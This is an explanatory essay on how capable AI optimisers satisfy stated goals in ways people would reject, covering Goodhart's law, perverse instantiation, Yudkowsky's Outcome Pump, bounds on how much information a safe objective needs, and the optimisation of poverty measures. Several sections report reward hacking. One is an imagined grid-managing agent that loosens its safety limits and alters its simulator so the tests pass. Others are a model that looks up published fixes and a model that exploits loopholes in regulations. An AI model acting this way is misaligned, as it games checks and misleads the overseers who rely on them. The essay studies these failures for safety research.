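# Literal goal-pursuit by capable AI and its unwanted side effects

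## What it means for a machine to take a goal literally

A machine takes a goal literally when it satisfies the goal as someone stated it, but in a way that person would reject. This happens because people state goals briefly and leave out much of what they care about, while a machine searching for the best way to meet a goal may take into account only what they stated.

In one thought experiment, a government tells a powerful AI system to end poverty. The system moves money and property to the poor so fast that banks, courts and tax offices stop working, but on the date the government set, nobody's income is below the poverty line. In another, someone tells a system to make people happy, and it drugs them but leaves their housing, health and work as they were.

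### The parts of a goal

The stated objective is the goal as the system receives it, in words, in code or as a number to maximise. In the poverty case, suppose it is to bring the share of people with incomes below a fixed line to zero within a year. The intended goal is what the government wanted, including the conditions it left unsaid, such as that people should have enough to live on, that they should still have it the year after, and that shops should have food to sell. Nobody writes these conditions down, because a human official would already understand them.

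Another question is how far a system should go beyond the literal words of an instruction. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the example of a system told to fetch coffee. The system might do only that, make the coffee the way the person likes it, or suggest tea because coffee would be bad for the person's health. The intended goal is coffee made the way the person likes it. Suggesting tea is more contentious because the system is starting to second-guess the person.

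An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions for those that score highest on an objective. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. A crude reward function for the poverty case is the negative of the poverty rate a year from now, so a rate of 9 per cent scores −9 and a rate of zero scores 0, the best possible.

The poverty rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. A ministry cannot observe hardship directly, but it can survey incomes. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines aim at the measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists several ways this happens, following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. They apply well to a poverty survey. Choosing the plan with the best survey result partly means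 choosing the plan that survey errors happened to favor. A drastic plan can change the economy so much that an income above the poverty line no longer buys enough food. Households that know what the survey counts can change their answers.

An omitted attribute is something people value that the stated objective gives no weight, such as working courts. Under the crude reward function, a plan that ruins the courts and a plan that spares them score the same if they leave the same share of people below the line. A side effect is a change that the system causes in pursuing the objective but that the objective does not count, such as the collapse of the courts. Many side effects are harmless, but those that damage an omitted attribute are a problem because the damage does not lower the optimiser's score.

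Engineers have seen a mild version of this with self-driving cars. The Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine in January 2020 that when people on the street are asked what they want from such a car, they say it should avoid collisions. But very safe cars drove too slowly and braked so often that passengers felt sick, and Sadigh had often sat behind one that had stalled in a San Francisco street because of something like a plastic bag in the wind. In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, so machines that optimise one will inevitably end up at odds with people. His premise is hard to dispute, but his conclusion needs more argument, because an incomplete objective can still lead to a good plan, depending on which plans the system can reach.

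### From King Midas to Bostrom

The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and when his wish was granted, his food turned to gold too. In a 2016 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Russell took the story to mean that a request is evidence of what a person wants and should not be taken as the final truth about it.

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man with a magic talisman wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending £200 as consolation. The man's second wish brings the son's ghost to the door, and his third sends it away.

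Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, retold tales of magic in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He noted that such tales commonly assume magic is literal-minded, and he thought automatic machines would behave in the same way. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If a military machine learns from a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, it may win on points and sacrifice national survival.

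Wiener's argument concerns speed as well as incomplete instructions. When a machine acts faster than people can follow, they lack the information they need to know when to stop it, even if the off switch works. Wiener compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their body. This leads to the article's best-known warning, that people who start such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had been saying something similar for a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a 1949 essay, which *The New York Times* commissioned and then turned down, in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what people ask of them and not what people ought to ask.

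Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He had written the IBM checkers program that Wiener used as evidence that a machine can come to outplay its own programmer. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote in the reply, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives in abridged form. He argued that a machine has no will and, barring a malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel was no less critical two decades later. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and objected to people blaming the computer for human failings.

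Samuel's reply weakens Wiener's case less than it first seems to. Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong without the machine having a will of its own. If a machine's results come only from what people put into it, they also reflect what people left out. The trouble starts with the intentions that "follow by rule", because the owner chose to maximise output without looking at where that led. Samuel even endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the machine's dangers are only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The two men disagreed about how much harm those shortcomings could do once a fast machine acted on them.

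In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal's wording in a way that defeats the intentions of the people who set it. For example, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. In a summary of the argument written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains that programmers fail to foresee such solutions because human habits and biases filter them out before anyone considers them, and that a machine may not have these filters.

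Bostrom accepts that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant. But if the system's final goal is the one in the code, knowing what the programmers meant gives it no reason to act on that meaning, except where doing so serves the coded goal. Danaher notes that critics, including Richard Loosemore, think this argument assumes a style of AI that nobody is obliged to build. Their criticism has become stronger since 2014, because people now give orders in ordinary language to systems that learned from human writing. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably such systems act on the meaning of an order.

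A machine that takes a goal literally acts only to achieve that goal, and any harm is incidental. This makes genies a slightly misleading comparison, because the genies of fiction look for the interpretation that will hurt, to prove a point about rash wishes. A reader's comment draws this distinction below *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book that traces perverse instantiation back to genies and Midas.

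Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects to the term "perverse instantiation" itself. Wolf-Brenner points out that people use AI largely to find solutions they have not thought of, and they cannot have intended those solutions. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game astonished its makers. If "unintended" means "unforeseen", that move was a perverse instantiation, which is absurd. Wolf-Brenner also questions whether someone who asks for a sandwich without mentioning that they are vegetarian can say the cook violated their intentions by serving ham and cheese.

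The point about move 37 is correct and is a good reason to define literal goal-pursuit by what the person who set the goal would reject. AlphaGo's makers had no reason to reject a winning move within the rules, whereas the vegetarian sends back the ham. Wolf-Brenner would blame the vague order rather than the cook, which seems fair, but the vegetarian still has a sandwich they won't eat.

### Incompetence, misuse and mislearned goals

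*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) contrasts harms from incompetence with harms from "misdirected competence", which come from systems that are good at what they do. An anti-poverty system that confuses people who share a name and pays the wrong households is incompetent. The poverty rate stays high, so the system does badly by its own measure, and a more skilful system would do better. Literal goal-pursuit is a case of misdirected competence, so making the system more skilful can make matters worse. Grace's notes illustrate the difference with a satnav. Someone who wires a satnav wrongly will probably get one that does not work, while someone who types in the wrong address will get efficient directions to the wrong place.

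In misuse, the harm comes from what the person wants. If a minister orders the system to pay only the districts that voted for the government, and it does, the stated objective matches the intended goal and the harm falls on everyone else. Better wording can't prevent this. Sienicki and Sienicki look instead to limits on access and on what a system will assist with.

A system may also learn a different goal from the one its developers specified, as Jha and colleagues note. If developers train it to reduce poverty, using records from a country where poverty fell whenever more people opened bank accounts, it might learn to open accounts and keep opening them in a country where the poor have nothing to deposit. This could happen even with a faultless reward function. Samuel's picture of the programmer who lays down the rules fits such a system poorly, because its developers train it on data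 instead of writing each rule.

These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against automatically blaming the objective when something goes wrong. An investigator has to trace the fault to the specification, the learning, the execution or some mixture of them. Whether trained systems pursue a stated objective at all is a separate empirical question.

### Why capability matters

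A weak system with a badly chosen objective is mostly a nuisance, because it can't cause extreme outcomes. Some invented figures for the poverty case show how that changes as systems become more capable. The stated score is minus the poverty rate after a year. The intended score is on the same scale but also counts damage to institutions.

| Plan | Poverty rate after a year | Institutions | Stated score | Intended score |
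|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol people in benefits they already qualify for | 9% | Intact | −9 | −9 |
| Phase in a cash payment | 4% | Intact | −4 | −4 |
| Seize and redistribute all wealth at once | 0% | Failing | 0 | −60 |

A system that can only send letters will choose the enrolment drive. One with access to the treasury's payments will choose the cash payment, which is a real improvement. One that controls every bank account and land register will choose the seizure. The reward function is the same in all three cases, and the two scores agreed exactly on every plan the weaker versions could carry out, so tests on those versions would have found nothing wrong.

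Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem in general form, with S(p) as the stated score of a plan p and H(p) as its intended score. The two do not have to be equal. If S is H multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, both scores rank the plans in the same order and the optimiser picks the same one. The difference matters when the plan with the highest S is one people would find unacceptable.

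They also prove a bound on the loss. Suppose S and H never differ by more than ε on any plan. Let p_S be the plan with the best stated score and p_H the plan with the best intended score. Then

H(p_H) ≤ S(p_H) + ε ≤ S(p_S) + ε ≤ H(p_S) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because p_S has the highest stated score. So the optimiser's choice is at most 2ε worse, by the intended goal, than the best plan. This bound assumes that the two scores differ by at most ε on every plan. In the table they differ by 0 on the first two plans and by 60 on the third, so ε is 60 and the bound allows a loss of up to 120. The actual loss is 56. Someone who had checked only the first two plans would have put ε at 0.

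Bostrom's argument concerns the far end of this scale, where a superintelligent system is so powerful that even a minor error in its goal could be catastrophic. Danaher's IEET summary adds the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to somebody 90 per cent similar to the intended person. The comparison is too strong as a general rule, because the bound shows that an error has only a small effect if it is small on every plan. But it describes well what can happen when the error is large on just the plans that only a powerful system can reach. Danaher admits being unsure how to judge the probability of such outlandish outcomes. A stronger system can also find useful plans that a weaker one would miss, as the cash payment shows.

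The question already matters for AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, now act on real accounts and services. They send email, fill in forms, change files and spend their users' money. An agent that books a gym class can do only tiny damage compared with a banking collapse, but Wiener's point about speed already applies to it, because it can finish the job before its user has read what it did, and the user can't take back a message once it has been sent.

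## A wish to rescue someone from a burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a thought experiment to test whether wording a goal more carefully can remedy literal goal-pursuit. A fire has trapped an elderly woman in a building. Her child uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but has an Outcome Pump, a fictional device that makes a described outcome happen.

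The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless the right outcome occurs. It has no mind and breaks no physical laws, and if the requested outcome is too improbable, the machine fails first. The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. Suppose the user tosses a fair coin, with a 99 per cent chance of a reset on heads and a 1 per cent chance on tails. Tails then becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, an outcome's final chance is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by its chance of not causing a reset.

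The pump doesn't accept requests in English, so the user specifies the wish through its scanners. The user holds up a photograph of the mother and selects her whole body. Using distance as a proxy for rescue, the user then makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air, away from the centre, which satisfies the stated objective very well.

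The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, which should rule out results that would appal the user. But the button can't cause a reset if the appalled user is unable to press it, which is what happens when a burning beam falls and crushes them as they reach for it.

### What each added condition leaves open

The user could forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's story, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then lists other things the user cares about, each of which can be added as a further condition.

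| The wish so far | A result that still satisfies it |
|---|---|
| She is far from the centre of the building | An explosion throws her body clear |
| ...and the building has not blown apart | She falls from a window and breaks her neck |
| ...and she is alive | She has terrible burns |
| ...and she is physically unhurt | A monster seizes her and carries her out, which traumatises her |
| ...and she is calm | A wormhole drops her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows |
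| ...and she is back with her family | Somebody else has died in her place |

Prohibitions alone would not be enough, because many of the user's values involve trade-offs. If the family dog ran to alert a fireman and a car then killed it, the user would accept that result but prefer one in which the dog lived. Yudkowsky asks whether saving the mother would be worth the life of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. A complete wish would have to settle such comparisons in advance.

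People reject a plan to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they imagine the explosion and see that she would die, not because they have a stored rule against it. Someone who adds each rejected plan to the wish records only the results of their judgment, one at a time, and the wish grows into an enormous table. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that a full description of a person's judgments would be finite, but thinks it would be long.

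That claim is plausible for a device that can bring about almost anything physically possible, but it is too strong for a weaker helper. A fire crew with a ladder can't open a wormhole, so you wouldn't need most of the conditions in the table when asking them for help.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the post. People had been citing the post as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He denies this and points out that the pump isn't an AI. His claim concerned the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of their shortest complete description. He writes that this length matters for what designers would have to get a superintelligence to want, but not for what it could understand.

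The clarification is fair to the text, but a dispute remains. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett asks whether MIRI's researchers should now think the problem is easier than they once did, given that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought AIs wouldn't understand human values.

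A language model is a much better interface for the rescue than a photograph and a distance. The user has far less to write, because they can type "get my mother out" and ask the model to rank the possible plans, and it will put the ladder above the explosion. But a good ranking helps only if the system carrying out the rescue acts on it, and only if the ranking stays good when a powerful search finds plans unlike any the model has learned about.

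### Why the same request works between people

If someone shouted "get my mother out of that building!" to a passer-by, the passer-by might help or pretend not to hear, but would not look for a way to blow up the building. The passer-by fills in the gaps in the request. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with how people rely on contracts that leave most things out.

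In economics, a complete contingent contract fixes the reward for every action in every possible situation. Hardly anyone can write one, because the parties can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and a court can't check some of the facts that matter. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or to let a court decide later with better information.

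Courts and custom supply the terms a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, hurt her reputation with other employers, or feel ashamed. Avoiding the vase is an implied term of her contract. Implied terms also protect her, since nobody would expect her to finish the work if the employer locked her out. Both sides can safely sign a short contract because they can predict how others would fill the gaps.

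A robot rewarded only for each box it moves has only the express terms to go on, as does the Outcome Pump. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building machines that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count those actions as a loss. They don't want designers to write the norms in by hand, because norms depend heavily on the situation. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients.

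The comparison with contracts explains very well why short instructions normally work, but it explains less about why the passer-by doesn't blow up the building. Fear of a lawsuit has little to do with that, because the passer-by never considers it. People who make contracts already share most of their values and can do only a limited range of things, so they leave fairly little for courts to settle. Courts also build up implied terms from past disputes. There is plenty of custom about broken vases and spoiled peas, but none about wormholes. A system that had learned every existing norm would still have to extend those norms to plans nobody had ever tried.

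### How much information a safe objective needs

Under stated assumptions, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on the length of a safe wish. Yudkowsky did not quantify that length.

In their model, a designer has an intended goal. A true reward function represents this goal by giving each outcome a number from −1 to 1. The designer sends an agent a message about the goal, such as code, written rules or a file of human choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent uses the message to construct a proxy reward function, which is the stated objective. It then learns how its environment works and does whatever has the highest expected proxy reward.

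Both reward functions are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The theorems don't cover deontological objectives, which score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two reference scores. The contemporary value is the best average score available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's goal. For example, a humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value is the best average score available from expertly pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's goal. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. In the cases that concern Marklund and colleagues, the primordial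 value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any score below it catastrophic.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), by the same three researchers, uses more intuitive reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as randomly drawn states of the world. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, while a catastrophe falls much of the way to the orthogonal value and undoes what people have built.

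Theorem 1 belongs to the March paper. Write T for the safety threshold, and B for the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues that unrelated objective. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Write p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's average performance is at or above the threshold, then

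information in the objective ≥ D / p,

where D = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true and proxy reward functions. This is roughly how many bits of information the stated objective contains about the intended goal, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fixed-length message must be at least this many bits long.

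D is a divergence, which measures how much two sets of odds differ. Here it grows with the amount of information the designer has to communicate to pick out a safe outcome. When safe outcomes are rarer, B is smaller and the designer has to communicate more.

Dividing by p accounts for the designer's ignorance of what will be possible. The user outside the fire doesn't know whether the stairs have burned or whether a ladder will reach the window. The agent may be unable to achieve the first good outcome the objective names, so the objective has to rank others behind it as fallbacks. If each outcome has probability p of being attainable, the agent will go through about 1/p of them before it finds one it can achieve.

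Suppose T is 0.5, B is 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), which comes to 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives 2.33 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues work through a simplified case that shows where the million comes from. One in 100 outcomes is safe, and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. For the agent to be safe half the time, its objective must rank a safe outcome first in half the groups, on average. This requires at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

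As plain text, 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, or a book of some 50,000 words, which is too long to say during a fire. But developers train language models on terabytes of text, and 290 kilobytes is a tiny fraction of that, although only some of the text bears on what people value. If the designer's message consisted only of choices between two outcomes, each choice would convey at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million choices, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

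Other inputs give very different answers. In the table below, T stays at 0.5.

| B | Attainability p | Lower bound | Size as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits | 290 bytes, a few sentences |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 2.33 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 3.98 million bits | 500 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 trillion | 2.33 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

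Making B ten times smaller less than doubles the bound, while making p ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. The bound therefore depends nearly entirely on attainability, which Marklund and colleagues don't measure. They discuss a coding agent that maintains a company's software, for which an outcome is an entire future history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one such outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes, so no message could be long enough if outcomes are that detailed.

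### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one reveals nothing about any other. An agent that learned it is bad for the mother to die at three o'clock would have no idea whether it is bad for her to die a minute later. People and trained neural networks don't reason like that. The theorem's result depends heavily on this assumption, because it forces the designer to describe good outcomes one by one.

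Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into known groups, so that all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Suppose all futures in which the mother gets out unhurt form one group, and a capable rescuer could bring about one of them in a third of fires. With the other figures unchanged, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to about 7.

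They doubt that grouping will solve the designer's problem in practice. Their argument uses a special case in which each action's result is certain and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, so p stays tiny. But this case leaves out the main advantage of grouping, that the agent needs only one outcome in the group to be attainable. If there are ten ways to bring the mother out safely, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being open, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is open.

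Theorem 2 may also understate the difficulty, because the agent already knows the boundaries of the groups. Much of the difficulty in Yudkowsky's story lies in drawing them. Somebody has to decide whether a woman who has no injuries but can't sleep for a year afterwards counts as unhurt. If the agent has to learn that from people, the information has moved from the ranking into the definition of the groups, where the theorem doesn't count it.

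Both theorems also assume that what the agent can attain is independent of what the designer values. Real buildings don't fit this assumption well, since people put in stairs and fire exits so that they can get out alive. In the November paper, Marklund and colleagues observe that the present state of the world usually carries information about human preferences, partly because people have spent a long time improving it and partly because they evolved to suit it, as with the oxygen in the air. An agent could pick up some of the missing bits by looking around. The March paper also proposes letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it works, by asking or observing, whereas the theorems fix the objective at the start.

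The theorem proves that a safe objective must be very long in a world where values don't generalise and nothing observable shows which outcomes are good. The actual world is more favourable than that, though nobody has shown by how much for an agent far more capable than the people instructing it. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already modelled a narrower problem in 2020, in which the objective leaves out some of the attributes that people value.

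### Weaker optimisation of a poor objective

Even a poor objective can be useful if the agent doesn't push it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this in Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts from a spread of harmless policies and pays a penalty for moving away from it. The optimisation pressure, λ, sets how much the proxy reward counts against that penalty. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some λ above zero will make the agent do better on average than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some harmless policies may turn out to be better than others.

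Under this rule, the agent's chance of choosing a policy is proportional to the policy's starting chance multiplied by e^(λ × expected proxy reward). The Outcome Pump follows the same formula if the chance of escaping a reset rises by a fixed factor with each metre between the mother and the building's centre. In an invented example, without the pump, the mother has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the middle of the building and a 10 per cent chance that a firefighter carries her to the pavement, 50 metres from the centre. She also has a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres.

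| Chance of escaping a reset | She stays inside | A firefighter rescues her | An explosion throws her out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every distance | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Rises tenfold every 25 metres | 8% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Rises tenfold every 10 metres | 0.005% | 50% | 50% |
| Rises tenfold every 5 metres | Almost 0% | 0.001% | 99.999% |

Distance is a bad objective in every row of the table, but a setting that favours it weakly raises the mother's chance of rescue from 10 to 92 per cent, because ordinary rescues are much more common than explosions that throw her clear. The disaster in Yudkowsky's story requires a setting that very strongly favours extra distance.

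Theorem 3 is less reassuring than the table's second row. It shows that some combination of proxy and pressure helps, but it gives no method for finding one and doesn't guarantee a large gain. Marklund and colleagues prove it with a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, so its errors aren't systematically related to what people want, whereas real objectives tend to be wrong in a consistent direction. The user would also need to know roughly how likely the explosion was to choose the right row in the table.

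Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or by stopping training early. As a result, the system also misses good plans it might otherwise have found. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar compromise from the contract theory of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test results, because a strong incentive to raise test scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure.

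### Patching failures one at a time

A more practical reply is that people can start with an imperfect objective, run the system, see what goes wrong and add a rule against it. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed rewards have been harmless, and that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it. But they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator could forbid both changes, but might discover them only through a catastrophic blackout.

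Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why one patch may lead to another. If an optimiser ranks a forbidden plan highest, its next choice is likely to be the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. In the entry's imagined example, programmers stop an AI from giving people heroin to make them happy, so it switches to cocaine. When they ban the known drugs, it starts planning research into a new one.

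The entry also lists three conditions under which this should happen: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the set of possible plans is too rich for anyone to check, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a designer who wants to ban the centre square can look at the other eight and confirm that none plays the same role.

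*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a language model to repair software faults. The model had been cheating by looking up the published repair, for instance in a newer release of the same program. Its developers removed such leaks, set a dedicated agent to hunt for more, and repeated the process until that agent could find no working exploit in any of the training environments. As far as the agent could tell, no more patches were needed. It helped that the developers could cut off access to the answers, which is more reliable than telling a model not to look.

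Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, got a less encouraging result in 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, but removed the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to score well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Each time it exploited one, they added a rule to close it, and any later strategy that broke an added rule earned nothing. In the systems based on real regulations, the model found loopholes corresponding to 61 per cent of the amendments that institutions had made. The patching never produced a stable set of rules, because each new rule redirected the model towards subtler loopholes.

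The set-up encouraged this to some extent. Liu and colleagues gave a higher reward to strategies that beat the previous best score, and a second language model worked out the consequences of each strategy. Real regulators, with the possible exception of tax authorities, don't face an opponent that starts again as soon as they publish an amendment.

A system might also learn from its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The robot could work out that it shouldn't break any vases, rather than needing a rule for every colour. More ambitiously, the post suggests that a system might infer from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children. A reader points out in a comment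 that this works when the rule people want is also the simplest one that fits the examples. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule may be to get the button pressed.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a system built to maximise something, minus a list of penalties for known bad solutions, looked "totally doomed". But he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one for that reason, and he expected sensible developers to try designs that don't maximise an explicit objective at all. Someone replied that advanced systems of any design would probably end up searching a rich set of options for the best-scoring one. Developers still use the approach Christiano dismissed. MiMo's developers, for example, trained it to maximise a score and blocked ways of cheating as they found them.

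## A programme to bring the poverty rate to zero

Governments have already adopted the goal of ending extreme poverty everywhere by 2030, as the first target in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The official indicator is the share of people living below the World Bank's international poverty line. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) projected that the world would miss the target, with 9 per cent of people still in extreme poverty in 2030.

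An optimiser can't work on "eradicate extreme poverty" until somebody turns it into a number. This means choosing an income below which a person counts as poor and a way of combining many people's poverty into one figure. The second choice largely determines who gets the money.

### The rate, the gap and the squared gap

The poverty rate counts someone a cent below the poverty line the same as someone with nothing. The poverty gap is the average shortfall from the line, counting people above it as zero. Economists usually divide the gap by the line, so a gap of 0.1 means the average shortfall is 10 per cent of the line.

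In 1984, James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke put both measures into one family. If z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the income of person i and n is the number of people in the whole population, then

P_α = (1/n) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α,

where the sum runs over the poor only. When α is 0, each poor person adds 1 to the sum, and the formula gives the poverty rate. When α is 1, it gives the poverty gap. When α is 2, it squares each shortfall, so a person 80 per cent below the line counts 16 times as much as a person 20 per cent below it.

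In an invented example, five people have incomes of 20, 50, 80, 90 and 95, the poverty line is 100, and the government has 35 to give away.

| Use of the money | Incomes afterwards | Poverty rate | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 50, 80, 90, 95 | 100% | 165 | 9,425 |
| Lift the three least poor to the line | 20, 50, 100, 100, 100 | 40% | 130 | 8,900 |
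| Give everyone 7 | 27, 57, 87, 97, 102 | 80% | 132 | 7,356 |
| Give the poorest 32.5 and the next 2.5 | 52.5, 52.5, 80, 90, 95 | 100% | 130 | 5,037.5 |

To minimise the poverty rate, an optimiser starts with the people who cost the least to lift above the poverty line. Lifting the first three costs 5, 10 and 20, which uses up the budget, so the two poorest people get nothing.

Any split that lifts nobody past the line cuts the total shortfall from 165 to 130, so an optimiser that minimises the shortfall has no basis for choosing among such splits. Giving everyone 7 does slightly worse because it takes the richest person to 102, which wastes 2.

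If the programme minimises the sum of squared shortfalls, each extra unit of money goes to whoever is furthest below the line. The poorest person gets the first 30, which brings them level with the second poorest, and the two share the last 5. Nobody crosses the line, so the programme would look like a total failure if judged only by the poverty rate.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990) proved in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy* that the pattern is general when the government knows everyone's income. If α is below 1, the best plan spends the whole budget on the richest of the poor. If α is above 1, the best plan raises the poorest to a common level. If α is 1, every plan that wastes nothing does equally well.

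Minimising the poverty rate can even leave money unspent. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example in which a policymaker lifts two of four poor people over the poverty line and has $600 left. That isn't enough to lift either of the other two over the line, so spending it on them wouldn't change the rate.

### Taking from the poorest

An optimiser that can take money as well as give it doesn't need a budget. In the five-person example, it could take 15 from the poorest person, leaving them with 5, and use it to lift the two richest to 100. The poverty rate would fall from 100 to 60 per cent. It could then take the poorest person's last 5 and another 15 from the second poorest to lift the third person, which would bring the rate down to 40 per cent, the same rate the government reached by spending 35.

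The economist Amartya Sen objected to the poverty rate on these grounds in *Poverty* (1976). He set out two conditions, that a measure of poverty should rise when a poor person loses income and when a poor person's income goes to someone richer. The rate fails both conditions. The gap meets the first but fails the second, since a transfer from one poor person to another leaves the total shortfall unchanged. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen pointed out that a transfer from a poor person to a richer one can never raise the rate, and called this "surely a perverse feature".

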